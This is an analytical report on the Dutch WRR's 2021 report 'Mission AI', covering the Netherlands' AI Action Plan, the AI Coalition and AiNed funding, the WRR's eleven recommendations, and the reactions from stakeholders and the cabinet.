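# The WRR report "Mission AI" and its critique of Dutch AI policy

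## Dutch AI policy before the report, 2018 to 2021

*Mission AI* (*Opgave AI* in Dutch) is a report on artificial intelligence that the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR in Dutch) published in November 2021. The Dutch government had asked for it in 2018, and an adapted English edition followed in 2023. The WRR compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the combustion engine, which it calls system technologies because they spread through a whole society, and it judged Dutch policy by how societies had absorbed those earlier technologies. That policy had two main parts, both from October 2019. The Strategic Action Plan for AI (the Action Plan) was the government's first joint policy on the subject, and the Netherlands AI Coalition (the AI Coalition) was a partnership of companies, government, research bodies and civil society. The government listed the Action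 Plan's measures and funding in two annexes, so counting them can partly show whether the two initiatives leaned too heavily on competitiveness and innovation.

### The WRR and the request of 2018

The WRR is a permanent council that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. Its founding Act, Staatsblad's *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), requires it to supply scientifically grounded information on developments that may affect society in the longer run, point out contradictions and bottlenecks in good time, and set out policy alternatives. The Crown appoints five to eleven members for five-year terms on the prime minister's nomination. In 2020 the council had eight members, supported by an academic staff (WRR, 2020). Its projects cut across policy fields and, according to the WRR's *Task and position* page, are meant to question assumptions and problem definitions that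 others take for granted, so its work includes criticizing existing policy.

The government pays the WRR's whole budget but does not set its work programme. An amending law, Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (1998), took the WRR out of the general law on advisory bodies and left it to set its own programme after consulting the prime minister. According to the WRR's *Independent position* page, it may decline a government request but in practice takes such requests very seriously.

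The WRR's advice is not binding. By law, the WRR submits its reports through the prime minister, who informs it of the cabinet's findings, and the reports become public. The WRR says the government is also legally required to respond within three months, although the Act as passed in 1976 sets no deadline.

The state secretary for economic affairs and climate policy requested a study of AI on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018, according to *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021), the letter with which the minister later sent the finished report to parliament. The subject was AI's effect on public values, meaning goods such as privacy, equality, safety and democratic control that people expect government to protect.

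The cabinet published the Action Plan sixteen months after the request for the WRR's study and about two years before the resulting report. The study is listed in the plan as the first action under the heading of public values and human rights. The cabinet had therefore already left part of the values question to the WRR, which probably explains in part why the plan covers it so thinly.

### The Action Plan

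Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs and climate policy, sent the Action Plan to the House of Representatives on 8 October 2019. She sent the covering letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2019), on behalf of herself and seven colleagues from the ministries of justice and security, social affairs and employment, education, and the interior. The ministries of defence, health, agriculture and foreign affairs were not among the senders, though the plan includes actions for each of them.

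The Dutch government's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* opens with growth, prosperity and well-being, then lists ageing, climate change and health care as problems AI will help with, and then warns about privacy, discrimination and autonomy. Its argument for acting is mostly about competition. The government wrote that the Netherlands must speed up the development and use of AI if it wants a place at the forefront of a globally competitive economy, and that companies decide whether the country leads or follows. The passage on urgency cites only one source, *AI voor Nederland*, a 2018 report by the employers' federation VNO-NCW and others, which the government called an important building block of its plan.

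The plan has three tracks. The first is about using social and economic opportunities, the second about creating the right conditions, and the third about "strengthening the foundations", which covers rights, trust, fair markets and security. The first annex contains 105 actions:

| Track | Subject | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | AI for societal challenges | 9 |
| | AI in government's own work | 14 |
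| | AI entrepreneurship | 13 |
| 2. Conditions | Research and innovation | 14 |
| | Education and skills | 20 |
| | Usable data | 5 |
| | Connectivity and computing power | 3 |
| 3. Foundations | Public values and human rights | 7 |
| | Trustworthy use of AI | 11 |
| | Open markets and consumer protection | 7 |
| | Security | 2 |

That makes 36 actions on opportunities (34%), 42 on conditions (40%) and 27 on foundations (26%). How uneven this looks depends on how the actions are grouped. Only 13 actions, an eighth of the total, are specifically about entrepreneurship, and the largest group is education, much of it general retraining policy in which AI plays a small part. But just 7 actions are about protecting public values and human rights, or 18 if those on trustworthy use are included.

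Under the entrepreneurship track, the government mostly promised to fund or set up support for businesses: start-up finance, a residence scheme for essential start-up staff, six liaison officers for start-ups in cities from San Francisco to Singapore, and regional hubs where small firms could get tools and training. For its own work, it planned an online AI course open to every civil servant, chatbots, and experiments in detecting poverty early. The conditions track included a national research agenda, digital literacy in the school curriculum, and talks with each sector about sharing data.

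The seven actions listed under public values and human rights are three commissioned studies (including the WRR's), a letter that the minister for legal protection had already sent, an exploration of certification for AI in the justice system, an inventory of the considerations in publishing government algorithms, and a "transparency lab" for public bodies. None of them creates a binding rule, because the government held that the necessary legislation was already in force or on its way. The actions on trust go a little further, with trials of the European ethics guidelines and an inquiry into whether supervisors were equipped to oversee algorithms.

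Anyone who reads only the Action Plan will underestimate how much attention the cabinet gave to rights in October 2019. Keijzer's letter was one of three that went to parliament together. The second dealt with AI, public values and human rights, and the third with safeguards against the risks of data analysis by government. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat explained that the Action Plan covers public values only briefly because their complexity called for separate treatment, and the Dutch government repeated this in the letter on rights. Still, the cabinet left the fuller treatment of rights out of the document it presented as its overarching approach to AI.

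On money the picture is less ambiguous. The Dutch government estimated its basic funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year, of which:

- €15 million helped companies take part in European technology programmes
- €11 million went through the economic affairs ministry to the applied-research organisation TNO, to public-private research and to regional development companies
- €10 million paid for defence-related security research at TNO
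- €5 million came from other ministries
- €4 million went to public-private research through the education ministry and the research council NWO

A national supercomputer cost another €18 million. The trade outlet Computable put public spending on AI in 2019 at €64 million, close to the total of those two sums, and reported an ambition to double it. The plan's funding annex has no line for supervision or legal protection. Elsewhere, the plan lists a €2.3 million research call on explainable, socially aware and responsible AI, which is its clearest funding for the values side. The annex surveyed research and innovation funding, so supervisors may still have received money, but it does show what the government counted as its investment in AI.

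The plan had no governance structure of its own. The government promised to revise it every year and would report progress as part of its wider digitalisation strategy, while each ministry monitored its own actions in its own way.

### The AI Coalition and AiNed

For the first track, the government relied on the AI Coalition, which started work on the same day. The coalition grew out of a Taskforce AI, whose members were the employers' organisations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, the economic affairs ministry, Philips, IBM, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, the firm Seedlink, TNO, and Dutch Digital Delta, the public-private team for the digital sector. *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen*, the Taskforce AI position paper that proposed the coalition, lists slightly different initiators: employers, the ministry, TNO, Dutch Digital Delta and the universities' association. Neither list includes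 a consumer, patient or civil-rights organisation.

The coalition had close ties to the ministry from the start. Cees Oudshoorn, director of the employers' organisations and chair of the taskforce, signed the foreword to the coalition's founding agenda together with Focco Vijselaar, the ministry's director-general for enterprise and innovation. In that agenda, the Nederlandse AI Coalitie (2019) described its work as complementary to the Action Plan, to which the taskforce had contributed. The ministry sat on the taskforce that helped to shape the plan, and it left much of the plan's first track to the coalition, the taskforce's successor. Dutch economic policy often works this way, and the government presented public-private partnership as a national strength. Because of this overlap, the Action Plan and the coalition are not independent evidence of Dutch priorities.

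The coalition's stated mission was to put the Netherlands among the European and world leaders in AI knowledge and use, within Dutch and European norms and values. Its eight targets for the first three years included ten tested applications, a European knowledge and innovation centre in the Netherlands, 400 extra researchers, workable ethical frameworks, and a top-three place in Europe for the success of Dutch AI start-ups. The agenda warns of a winner-takes-all economy in which latecomers fall behind permanently. It also distinguishes the Dutch aim from state control and from a shareholder capitalism with too little grounding in society.

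Working groups did the substantive work. Some dealt with a field of application, such as energy, industry, or safety and justice. Others dealt with one of five "building blocks" shared by all fields: human capital, research and innovation, data sharing, societal acceptance and inclusion, and start-ups and scale-ups. The group on societal acceptance and inclusion was to involve end users and draw up ethical, legal and social frameworks with them. But as the group's name suggests, the agenda describes this work as a way of *obtaining* society's acceptance of AI, which leaves little room for the possibility that people might consider a particular application fairly and still not want it.

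A strategy team set the coalition's course. Its members came from research and education, government, business, and end users and society, and the participants chose five more. A programme team brought the working groups together, and a small office under a coalition manager ran daily affairs. For full participation, companies with a turnover above €25 million paid €15,000 a year and other organisations paid €1,000. Participants also contributed several working days a month, and the ministry promised a substantial contribution to cover running costs. At its launch, the coalition was aiming for €2 billion in public and private investment over seven years. Membership grew quickly from the 65 parties that Computable counted at the launch. In April 2021, the government reported more than 250 participants when it announced a funding decision, while the coalition's own statement on that decision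 mentioned more than 400 organisations.

One of the coalition's declared tasks was to lobby for extra AI funding. The main result was AiNed, an investment programme that the coalition drew up for the National Growth Fund, a €20 billion government fund. Keijzer submitted the proposal in September 2020. In April 2021 the cabinet announced €276 million for the first phase, about six times the yearly amount in the Action Plan. In *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost* (2021), the Dutch government promised to focus on the sectors that would raise the country's earning capacity most: high-tech industry, transport, logistics, energy and health. The NL AIC, whose strategy team Oudshoorn now chaired, expected that such an approach could add up to 1.6% to gross domestic product.

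According to *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (Rijsdijk and Oosterhuis, 2025), the cabinet had awarded only €44 million of the headline figure outright. Another €44 million was conditional and €188 million was reserved. The cabinet released €116.5 million of the reserve in April 2022 and converted the conditional part into a €28.5 million award in July 2024, which brought the total awarded to €189 million.

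AiNed is the strongest single piece of evidence for an economic tilt in Dutch AI policy, but every applicant to the Growth Fund had to argue in economic terms because the fund exists to raise structural GDP. The AiNed proposal still included work on ethical, legal and social frameworks, and the fund's advisory committee listed unclear frameworks and poor public knowledge of AI among the problems still to solve, as Rijsdijk and Oosterhuis also record. The economic priority shows in the earlier decision to seek large-scale AI funding from a fund for economic growth.

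Meanwhile, the Dutch debate had turned to the harm that government algorithms can do. In 2020 a court prohibited System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government system for tracing fraud. In the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The WRR attributes the scandal to the tax administration's use of algorithms to detect supposedly fraudulent claims. The scandal brought down prime minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021, three months before the AiNed award.

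## What the report found wanting, November 2021

In 2018 the government essentially asked the WRR how AI affects public values and whether the government's instruments were adequate. The WRR repeated both questions in *Opgave AI*, its slides for parliament's committee on digital affairs. *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, first asked what kind of technology AI is, rather than starting with a list of values at risk and checking the law on each. It then judged Dutch policy by what earlier technologies of that kind had required of governments.

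"Mission AI" drew on literature, policy documents and interviews with more than 170 outside experts. Four came from the AI Coalition, including two of its leading figures, Kees van der Klauw and Emile Aarts. The WRR also spoke to Keijzer, to Vijselaar at her ministry and to Oudshoorn of the employers' federation, so the people who had shaped the policy could explain it before the WRR criticised it.

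### AI as a system technology

In 1992, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a "general-purpose technology", one with uses throughout the economy. Such a technology must spread to many sectors, keep getting better and cheaper, and set off further inventions that raise productivity. The WRR concluded that AI meets all three criteria. AI's spread and improvement were plain by 2021, but the WRR conceded that AI was too new to have proven productivity gains and relied instead on forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC.

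The WRR then replaced the economists' term "general-purpose technology" with "system technology". Most research on general-purpose technologies measures economic growth, whereas Sheikh and colleagues wanted to study how a technology changes the way people live and work. "System" refers both to the other technologies AI needs, such as data, chips and networks, and to the parts of society AI changes.

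This classification affects how a government can protect public values. When cars first appeared, people expected them to make cities cleaner by getting rid of horse manure. They did, and then caused pollution of their own. Nobody drawing up a list of the car's effects in 1900 would have included suburbs or youth culture. The WRR argued that AI could likewise affect any value that matters in a place where people use it, so any list will be incomplete. Instead of a list, it proposed five tasks that every society has to take on with such a technology:

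| Task | Question | Example from history |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What is the technology? | Thomas Edison experimented on a dog to make people fear his rival's alternating current |
| Contextualisation | How will it work in practice? | Cars needed a road network, which US federal laws of 1916 and 1921 helped to create |
| Engagement | Who should be involved? | An activist engineer in the Netherlands invented the speed hump in 1970 |
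| Regulation | What rules are needed? | The Netherlands set an urban speed limit in 1957 but no motorway limit until 1974 |
| Positioning | How does the country relate to others? | Britain and the United States each tried to dominate radio, and other countries built their own stations |

The WRR expects government's role in AI to grow because it grew with earlier technologies. Private companies built the first railways in Britain and the United States. Governments later regulated them, and many European states eventually ran their own. As a technology spreads, its effects become clearer, people come to depend on it, and a few companies may gain so much power that governments step in, as the United States did when it broke up Standard Oil.

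The WRR used the Collingridge dilemma to explain the drawback of waiting. Early in a technology's development, a government can set rules fairly easily but doesn't know which ones it needs. Later it knows, but by then companies and people's habits have adapted to the technology and are hard to change. The WRR therefore wanted the Dutch government to take on a larger role early.

The history makes it plausible that government will have to do more about AI, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do first. The WRR itself said that it was looking for general patterns and that history does not simply repeat itself. It chose its examples for their relevance and did not test the pattern on a full set of technologies. The five tasks are also so broad that no two-year-old policy could have met them all.

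### Public education and learning within government

The WRR's most direct criticism of the Action Plan was that it confined public education about AI to the classroom and the workplace. Sheikh and colleagues objected that people might conclude that AI was a worry for later, or only for certain occupations, when everyone would need a basic understanding of it. The criticism concerned whom the government wanted to reach, not neglect of education, which was the largest group of actions in the plan.

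As a remedy, the WRR proposed information campaigns and algorithm registers, in which public bodies publish which algorithms they use and why. Amsterdam already had a register, whose entries included the algorithms behind parking enforcement and action against illegal subletting, the data used to train them and how officials handled bias. The WRR thought registers would add little unless they also led officials and citizens to discuss the use of AI.

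The WRR thought officials also had to learn, because it saw the government swinging between two extremes. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the government announced a tracing app as an important part of its response without anyone asking whether doctors and health services would have preferred something else. After SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, a "technophobic" reflex made the government hesitate to use algorithms at all. The WRR considered this a loss too, because it meant missing chances to improve public services. It advised agencies to start with small projects, evaluate them often and allow for mistakes, as long as these did not damage civic values. This condition is hard to meet in a service like benefits, where a mistake can ruin a household before the next evaluation.

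To demystify AI, the WRR also tried to dispel fears it thought groundless, and it called the idea that malevolent AI might take over the world unrealistic. That judgement has become harder to defend since 2023, when leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

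### Choosing the fields for AI

The AI Coalition was already drawing up plans to stimulate AI in various sectors. The WRR did not object to these plans, but it wanted the government to steer them by choosing a "national AI identity", meaning the fields in which the Netherlands would develop and use AI. A small country cannot support everything, and the market will not make all the surrounding changes that AI needs, just as carmakers did not build the motorways.

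One of the WRR's examples was agriculture, where a few suppliers dominated the sale of models, analytical tools, algorithms and information services in parts of the sector. The WRR did not spell out the consequences, but if a sector plan succeeds and far more farmers start using AI, most of them will buy it from the same few suppliers and become dependent on them. An industry partnership whose target is more use has little reason to prevent this. A government that had chosen agriculture as a priority could attach conditions to its support, for instance on who controls a farm's data.

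Scientists at Dutch university hospitals often trained their algorithms on American patient data, because Dutch data were inaccessible or required a confusing application process. Dutch hospitals kept separate systems that did not always work together. France had centralised databases, which was one reason it made health a pillar of its AI strategy. In health care, the Dutch government would have to organise the data before companies could do much.

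The WRR suggested two grounds for choosing a field and did not rank them. Economic strength pointed to agriculture, horticulture, infrastructure and logistics, while public importance pointed to health care and good governance. The government had picked AiNed's priority sectors on economic grounds alone, so the WRR's addition was public importance.

The WRR recommended carrying out the choice by identifying each field's technical needs and using government purchasing to create demand. Purchasing seems a stronger tool in health care and public administration than in farming, where the state buys little of what farmers use.

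Even a well-chosen system can fail if people use it poorly. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft. It had learned that thieves strike where people gather, and people gather in parks, but cars are not allowed there. An officer with common sense will ignore such advice, but people who are used to a program being right tend to stop questioning it. The WRR therefore proposed training and certificates, or even an AI licence, for those responsible for such systems.

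### Who takes part in the discussion

According to the WRR, a fairly narrow group of technical specialists dominated the discussion of AI. Digital-rights groups such as Bits of Freedom and Privacy First understood the subject well and could get it onto the political agenda, but most organisations that represent particular groups of people could not. The WRR named the trade union federation FNV, the patients' group De Cliëntenraad, the anti-discrimination body Artikel 1 and the tenants' union Woonbond as absent from the discussion, and gave their limited knowledge of the technology as a major reason.

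This matters because these organisations know things engineers don't. A tenants' union will hear early if a landlord's software keeps turning away the same kind of applicant. The WRR wanted the government to fund training for such groups, consult them early and involve works councils, the elected staff bodies in Dutch companies. Employers already needed a works council's consent to process employees' personal data, but the councils had not yet dealt adequately with AI that monitors staff.

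The WRR's own list of people consulted has a similar gap. It includes Privacy First, the national human rights institute and the National Ombudsman, but no trade union, patients' group or tenants' group. The criticism is still valid, and this omission suggests how easily such groups are left out.

A second proposal was to make feedback mandatory for government applications of AI, both from the officials who work with a system and from the citizens it affects. The WRR observed that developers test their systems thoroughly in the laboratory but often pay much less attention to the results once they are in use. It called the childcare benefits scandal a tragic example of what can happen without such feedback.

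### Regulation and the contest between nations

The WRR argued that lawmakers were reacting to acute, separate problems, such as bias or the use of algorithms against fraud, and losing sight of larger changes. It named three: growing surveillance, the power of a few technology companies, and the public sector's dependence on private suppliers. In Dutch higher education, for instance, very few providers controlled the supply of certain crucial digital components.

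"Mission AI" proposed a broad legislative agenda, modelled on a 1998 policy paper that set out the Dutch government's plans for internet law. The agenda would cover near-term matters such as liability and automated decisions, and the question of where society wants to use AI at all. The WRR also recommended that the government reform competition law faster and take control of core digital facilities in critical fields, building them itself where necessary.

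This went well beyond the cabinet's 2019 position that the necessary legislation was in force or on its way. The WRR agreed that existing rules were enough for a variety of applications. It also supported the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk, but thought a law focused on managing risks would leave many issues unresolved.

On foreign policy, the WRR proposed "AI diplomacy", meaning co-operation on research, applications, rules and technical standards, mainly within the European Union. It argued against treating AI as a contest that one country wins at the expense of others. It took CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Switzerland, as its model for what Europe can achieve by pooling research money. A second recommendation concerned security, where the WRR worried about online disinformation and the trade in surveillance technology with authoritarian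 states.

Some of the history behind this advice is weak. The WRR wrote that American export controls had backfired, because the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. But by the WRR's own account, Congress passed the strict export law only in 1999, so the law can't have caused most of that fall. The WRR's case for co-operation is stronger where it relies on the Netherlands' own position. Dutch chip firms such as ASML and NXP were already caught up in the trade conflict between the United States and China, and the country had little power to protect them alone.

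### The co-ordination centre

Many parts of government were dealing with AI but knew little about how to do so. Some worked together, but Sheikh and colleagues found no structurally co-ordinated approach. Their final recommendation was an AI co-ordination centre with four functions:

- a platform where government organisations could work together, and a contact point for international bodies
- a source of knowledge, with a yearly survey of AI in the Netherlands that parliament would discuss
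- practical support for the other recommendations, such as developing an AI licence for civil servants
- an independent position under one or more ministries, with advice from a council of outside experts

In the slides for parliament, the WRR added that the centre could alert politicians to new developments and help the three ministries that led on digital policy to deal with the rest.

The centre would have no power to make policy, at least at first. To make sure somebody acted on the centre's findings, the WRR wanted to tie it to a ministerial subcommittee, where the ministers concerned would discuss digital matters outside the full cabinet. Computable explained that such a subcommittee is permanent, while a ministerial committee lasts only as long as the cabinet that set it up.

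The WRR considered two stronger options, a separate ministry and a dedicated regulator, but called both premature because they would take years to build and might duplicate the work of existing bodies. It also thought it nearly impossible for a single algorithm authority to know the rules and practices of fields as different as health care and defence. This caution is in tension with the WRR's warning about acting too late. If companies and habits become established early, a centre that can only connect and advise may not be able to change their course. The WRR left the decision on stronger powers for a later phase.

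### Did the WRR find Dutch policy too economic?

In its conclusions and recommendations, the WRR did not write that Dutch AI policy leaned too heavily on competitiveness and innovation, although that is a common summary of the report. It criticised the Action Plan by name only once there, over public education. It mentioned the coalition when discussing the sector plans and when praising an online course the coalition had helped to launch. It also listed the National Growth Fund, which pays for AiNed, among the government's useful initiatives.

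The summary is a reasonable inference. Most of the gaps the WRR identified were on the social side of policy: public understanding, the voice of civil society, and rules on surveillance and corporate power. It wrote that AI is "not only an economic good" and that technical experts and technology firms should not be left to weigh conflicting values alone. The imbalance also shows in the Action Plan's funding annex, which has no line for supervision, and in the coalition's founders, who included no consumer or patient group, though the WRR did not make that comparison itself.

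The way the report was presented to readers probably reinforced the summary. The WRR selected the recommendations it thought most relevant to the members of the digital affairs committee. The slides in *Opgave AI* covered learning, civil society, regulation and the co-ordination centre, but left out the recommendations on the national AI identity and on competitiveness. A member who saw only the slides would have thought the report much less concerned with economics. Computable gave a fuller account, which included both the concern that the interests of large companies would dominate the development of AI and the advice to safeguard the country's earning power.

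That advice is the main evidence against the summary. The WRR wrote that the Netherlands must not fall behind neighbours that were investing heavily, and its ninth recommendation begins "Strengthen the competitiveness of the Netherlands". Half of its case for a national AI identity concerned protecting Dutch industry's market share and finding new revenue. It also denied that rules and commercial success conflict. Driving tests, seat belts and insurance had made people more willing to use cars, and it expected good rules to do the same for AI.

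The WRR disputed how the government pursued economic success. It thought the government left too many choices to the market, and would compete better by working with European partners than by racing them. It headed its proposals on regulation *van reactie naar regie*, roughly "from reacting to taking charge", which describes its complaint better than "too economic" does.

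## How the coalition and the ministries replied, 2021 to 2022

Kees van der Klauw, manager of the AI Coalition (NL AIC), said in its statement that the coalition fully supported the WRR's conclusions and recommendations, which he found very much in line with the goals it had set two years earlier. He mentioned the urgency, the involvement of all stakeholders and the social debate, and said the coalition was glad to help carry out the recommendations.

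The coalition could easily say that the report was in line with its existing goals, because the WRR had not criticised the coalition directly. Reading the report this way also gave it little reason to change those goals. Yet some of the recommendations would have changed the coalition's position. If the government chose the fields for AI, the coalition's sector plans would have to follow that choice. If trade unions and patients' groups learned enough to judge AI for themselves, some would probably oppose applications that coalition members wanted to sell. Van der Klauw did not say whether the coalition would accept either change. He also gave no opinion on laws to limit the power of large technology companies, although IBM had sat on the taskforce from which the coalition grew.

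### What others took from the report

In spring 2022, the House of Representatives' committee on digital affairs asked several organisations which three points from the report it should concentrate on, and where the law on AI had gaps or overlaps. The coalition's reply of 10 May was more critical than its first statement, but most of the criticism was of the government. In *Inbreng AI visie Nederlandse AI Coalitie t.b.v. Tweede Kamer Commissie*, Van der Klauw and den Bruinen (2022) complained that politicians still showed too little urgency. The Action Plan was more than two years old, its progress was unclear, and the cabinet had only recently awarded part of the Growth Fund money for AI.

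The coalition asked the government to stimulate good applications of AI instead of only banning risky ones, and called this a constructive way to carry out the WRR's two recommendations on legislation. It approved of the principles behind European privacy law and the proposed AI Act, but argued that rules alone would scare off Dutch and European companies, which had started late, while established firms grew into monopolies. The worry is reasonable, since small firms can spend less on lawyers than large ones. But one of the two recommendations was to legislate against surveillance and concentrated power, and supporting good applications does not limit either of them.

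The coalition also wanted test beds, in which companies could try out AI within legal limits while supervisors took part. Van der Klauw and den Bruinen conceded that citizens still rarely join in such work, which supports the WRR's complaint that too narrow a group is involved in AI. Test beds are only a partial remedy, because citizens who take part in them help to improve an application, while a tenants' union with its own expertise can also oppose it.

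The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom concentrated on the law. Its *schriftelijke inbreng kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022) argued that the draft AI Act gave people subjected to an AI system no insight into how it worked and no means of redress. Existing privacy law would not fill the gap, because it applies only to personal data, and an organisation can build a profile of a type of person before linking it to anyone. The group also wanted a wider ban on biometric surveillance, since the draft covered live face recognition by law enforcement but not searches of old footage or use by companies.

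The national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2022), raised a related problem with discrimination law. A recruitment system that rewards unbroken years of work looks neutral but disadvantages women, who more often interrupt their careers to care for children. Dutch equality law relies on complaints, and a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used AI. The institute therefore proposed introducing expert supervision and reversing the burden of proof when an organisation cannot explain its system. It also backed the WRR's call to support civil-society organisations, at least those that investigate AI.

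Employers cared most about who would enforce the rules. *Toezicht op AI*, which the employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland published in November 2022, cited the WRR in support of the view that existing supervisors had enough powers. The federations opposed a single AI supervisor and proposed a council of supervisors, the "NLAI Raad", to co-ordinate the work and settle disputes. The WRR had also doubted that one authority could know every field, so their objection had some merit. Their other objection, that no minister answers to parliament for an independent supervisor's actions, was weaker because they did not explain which minister would answer for the council's decisions.

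### Eleven months until the cabinet's reply

The cabinet took much longer to respond. On 8 December 2021, Blok told parliament that the substantive reply should be left to the next cabinet because the report was long, its tasks were complex and it made many recommendations. Rutte's third cabinet had resigned in January 2021 and was only a caretaker. Blok thought the reply could come before the summer of 2022, depending on when the new cabinet took office. The new cabinet took office in January 2022 but did not reply until October, far beyond the three months that the WRR considers the legal limit.

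While the committee on digital affairs waited for the cabinet's response, its clerk asked the new minister of economic affairs and climate policy, Micky Adriaansens, to address whether laws and rules would be workable in practice (Boeve, 2022, *Verzoek inzake de kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie’*). This was the committee's only request, and a narrow one given the report's eleven recommendations. The cabinet took it up and promised practicability tests for three of the measures it later announced.

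The Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, gave the committee broader advice in *Versterking kennispositie AI commissie Digitale Zaken* (12 May 2022). It named contextualisation and regulation as the core of the committee's work. It argued that political choices become visible only in a concrete application, when it is clear which groups stand to win or lose. A single service can also fall under many laws. Political advertising aimed at small groups of voters, for example, involves privacy, election, media, consumer and competition law.

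The institute therefore advised the committee to keep an overview across sectors and work with other parliamentary committees. It wanted the cabinet to analyse gaps in the law and the committee to debate that analysis. It also urged members to keep checking how the Netherlands organised supervision after new laws had passed. The governing parties had announced an algorithm supervisor in their agreement, but questions remained about how it would work.

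Members could not yet put these points to ministers in a debate on AI, because the committee had decided to wait for the cabinet's reply (Tweede Kamer, *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 18 mei 2022*, 2022). The committee later scheduled the debate for 6 October, but the House moved it to 25 January 2023. The cabinet sent its reply on 7 October 2022.

### The answer to each recommendation

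Five ministers and one state secretary signed the reply. They were responsible for economic affairs, justice and security, legal protection, foreign affairs, foreign trade and digitalisation. The ministers of health and agriculture did not sign, although the WRR had discussed both fields as candidates for a national AI identity.

In the Dutch cabinet's covering letter, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2022), ministers thanked the WRR for a thorough report and accepted that AI is a system technology. They added that AI's influence on public values is not only negative, and said that AI policy aims to increase trust in AI systems and make the most of opportunities. They presented the Action Plan and the AI Coalition as the basis of an integrated approach, and wrote that more was still needed. They did not defend the policy against the charge of being too economic, which the WRR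 had not made in those words.

The ministers answered the recommendations one by one in an annex, the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*. They did not label their answers, so the labels in the table are this report's own. "Accepted" means that the cabinet agreed and promised a substantial new measure. "Already under way" means that it relied mainly on existing plans or European law.

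| | The WRR's recommendation | The cabinet's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government | Training for officials, small projects and a framework for using algorithms | Already under way |
| 2 | Improve public understanding, starting with algorithm registers | A register that will become compulsory for public bodies, and money for digital skills | Accepted |
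| 3 | Choose a national AI identity | Knowledge that many sectors can use | Declined |
| 4 | Train and certify people who work with AI | Research labs, courses and the AI Act, but no certification system | Already under way |
| 5 | Help civil-society organisations to deal with AI | Existing partnerships, courses and a working group | Already under way |
| 6 | Organise feedback between developers, users and people affected | The AI Act, a guideline from 2021 and citizens' panels | Already under way |
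| 7 | Draw up a broad legislative agenda | A choice of instruments case by case | Declined |
| 8 | Legislate on surveillance and concentrated power | European laws on AI, data and online platforms | Already under way |
| 9 | Strengthen competitiveness through AI diplomacy | European programmes, treaty talks and trade missions | Already under way |
| 10 | Defend the country against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship | Export controls, investment screening and threat reports | Already under way |
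| 11 | Set up an AI co-ordination centre tied to a ministerial subcommittee | A committee of senior officials and regular consultation | Declined |

By this test the cabinet accepted one recommendation, declined three and answered seven by pointing to work already in progress. A looser test would count more recommendations as accepted, because the cabinet also explicitly endorsed the advice on learning and on feedback. Pointing to existing work was sometimes a fair reply. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, consulted panels of about 250 citizens while developing, using and evaluating its algorithms, which is close to what the WRR wanted.

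Still, existing work often covered only part of a recommendation. The cabinet wrote that the draft AI Act required feedback between developers, users and the citizens affected. But the only duties it gave as examples were that developers had to explain the system to users and users had to report risks to developers. In April, Bits of Freedom had warned the committee about the missing link to citizens.

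The clearest gain was the algorithm register, which would include at least all high-risk algorithms. The cabinet asked the organisations involved to publish as many of their recently audited algorithms as possible before the end of the year. It had based the promise of a register partly on a parliamentary paper from the 2020–21 session, before "Mission AI" appeared, so the WRR deserves only some of the credit. Funding for digital skills was €2 million a year from 2022 to 2026, or about €10 million in total, compared with the €116.5 million the cabinet had released for AiNed in April 2022. However, schools would get separate funding for digital education.

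The cabinet went further on supervision than the WRR had advised. The WRR had called a dedicated regulator premature and wanted an AI co-ordination centre first, but the cabinet promised to set up the algorithm supervisor during 2023 and to give the data protection authority a permanent budget increase. It announced no co-ordination centre and left co-ordination between ministries to a new committee of officials that dealt with digital policy as a whole.

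### Why the cabinet would not choose fields or draw up an agenda

The cabinet argued against a national AI identity on the grounds that AI affects almost everything. Under the Action Plan it had chosen not to back specific fields and had aimed for knowledge useful in several sectors, such as how to share data or train staff. It regarded AI as a means of reaching each sector's goals. It named "human-centred AI", meaning systems that are transparent, explainable and free of discrimination, as the core value of a Dutch AI identity. This answer concerned the qualities AI should have, although the WRR had asked where to use it.

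General knowledge is useful across sectors, because a good method for sharing data can help both a farmer and a hospital. The Dutch cabinet declined to choose priority sectors, but it listed energy, health care, transport and logistics, and the technical industry as sectors in which the coalition and AiNed were applying that knowledge. Dutch policy therefore did have priority sectors, which the government had picked for AiNed on economic grounds. By declining to choose, the cabinet left that selection in place and avoided a public decision on whether other fields mattered more. It also did not answer the second half of the recommendation, which was to find out what technical changes each chosen field needed. Dutch hospitals, for example, have separate computer systems that general knowledge about data sharing does not connect.

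The cabinet agreed that government should take an active, steering role in regulation, but thought it made no sense "to make broad choices in advance" about how to regulate. It said the right instrument depended on the context and could be a law, a subsidy, guidance or self-regulation. It also argued that existing law already protected public values and that European law would add what was missing. In November 2020 it had told parliament that the general legal framework was broadly fit for algorithms.

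The Rathenau Institute had also written that only a concrete application shows which laws apply, so the cabinet's caution had some support. In its slides for parliament, *Opgave AI*, the WRR wanted the agenda to specify policy goals, a philosophy of steering, instruments and implementation. The objection also applies to the instruments, which are hard to specify before knowing the problem. But a government can set a goal, such as less surveillance in public space, before it knows which law will achieve it, and the cabinet gave no reason for leaving such decisions open.

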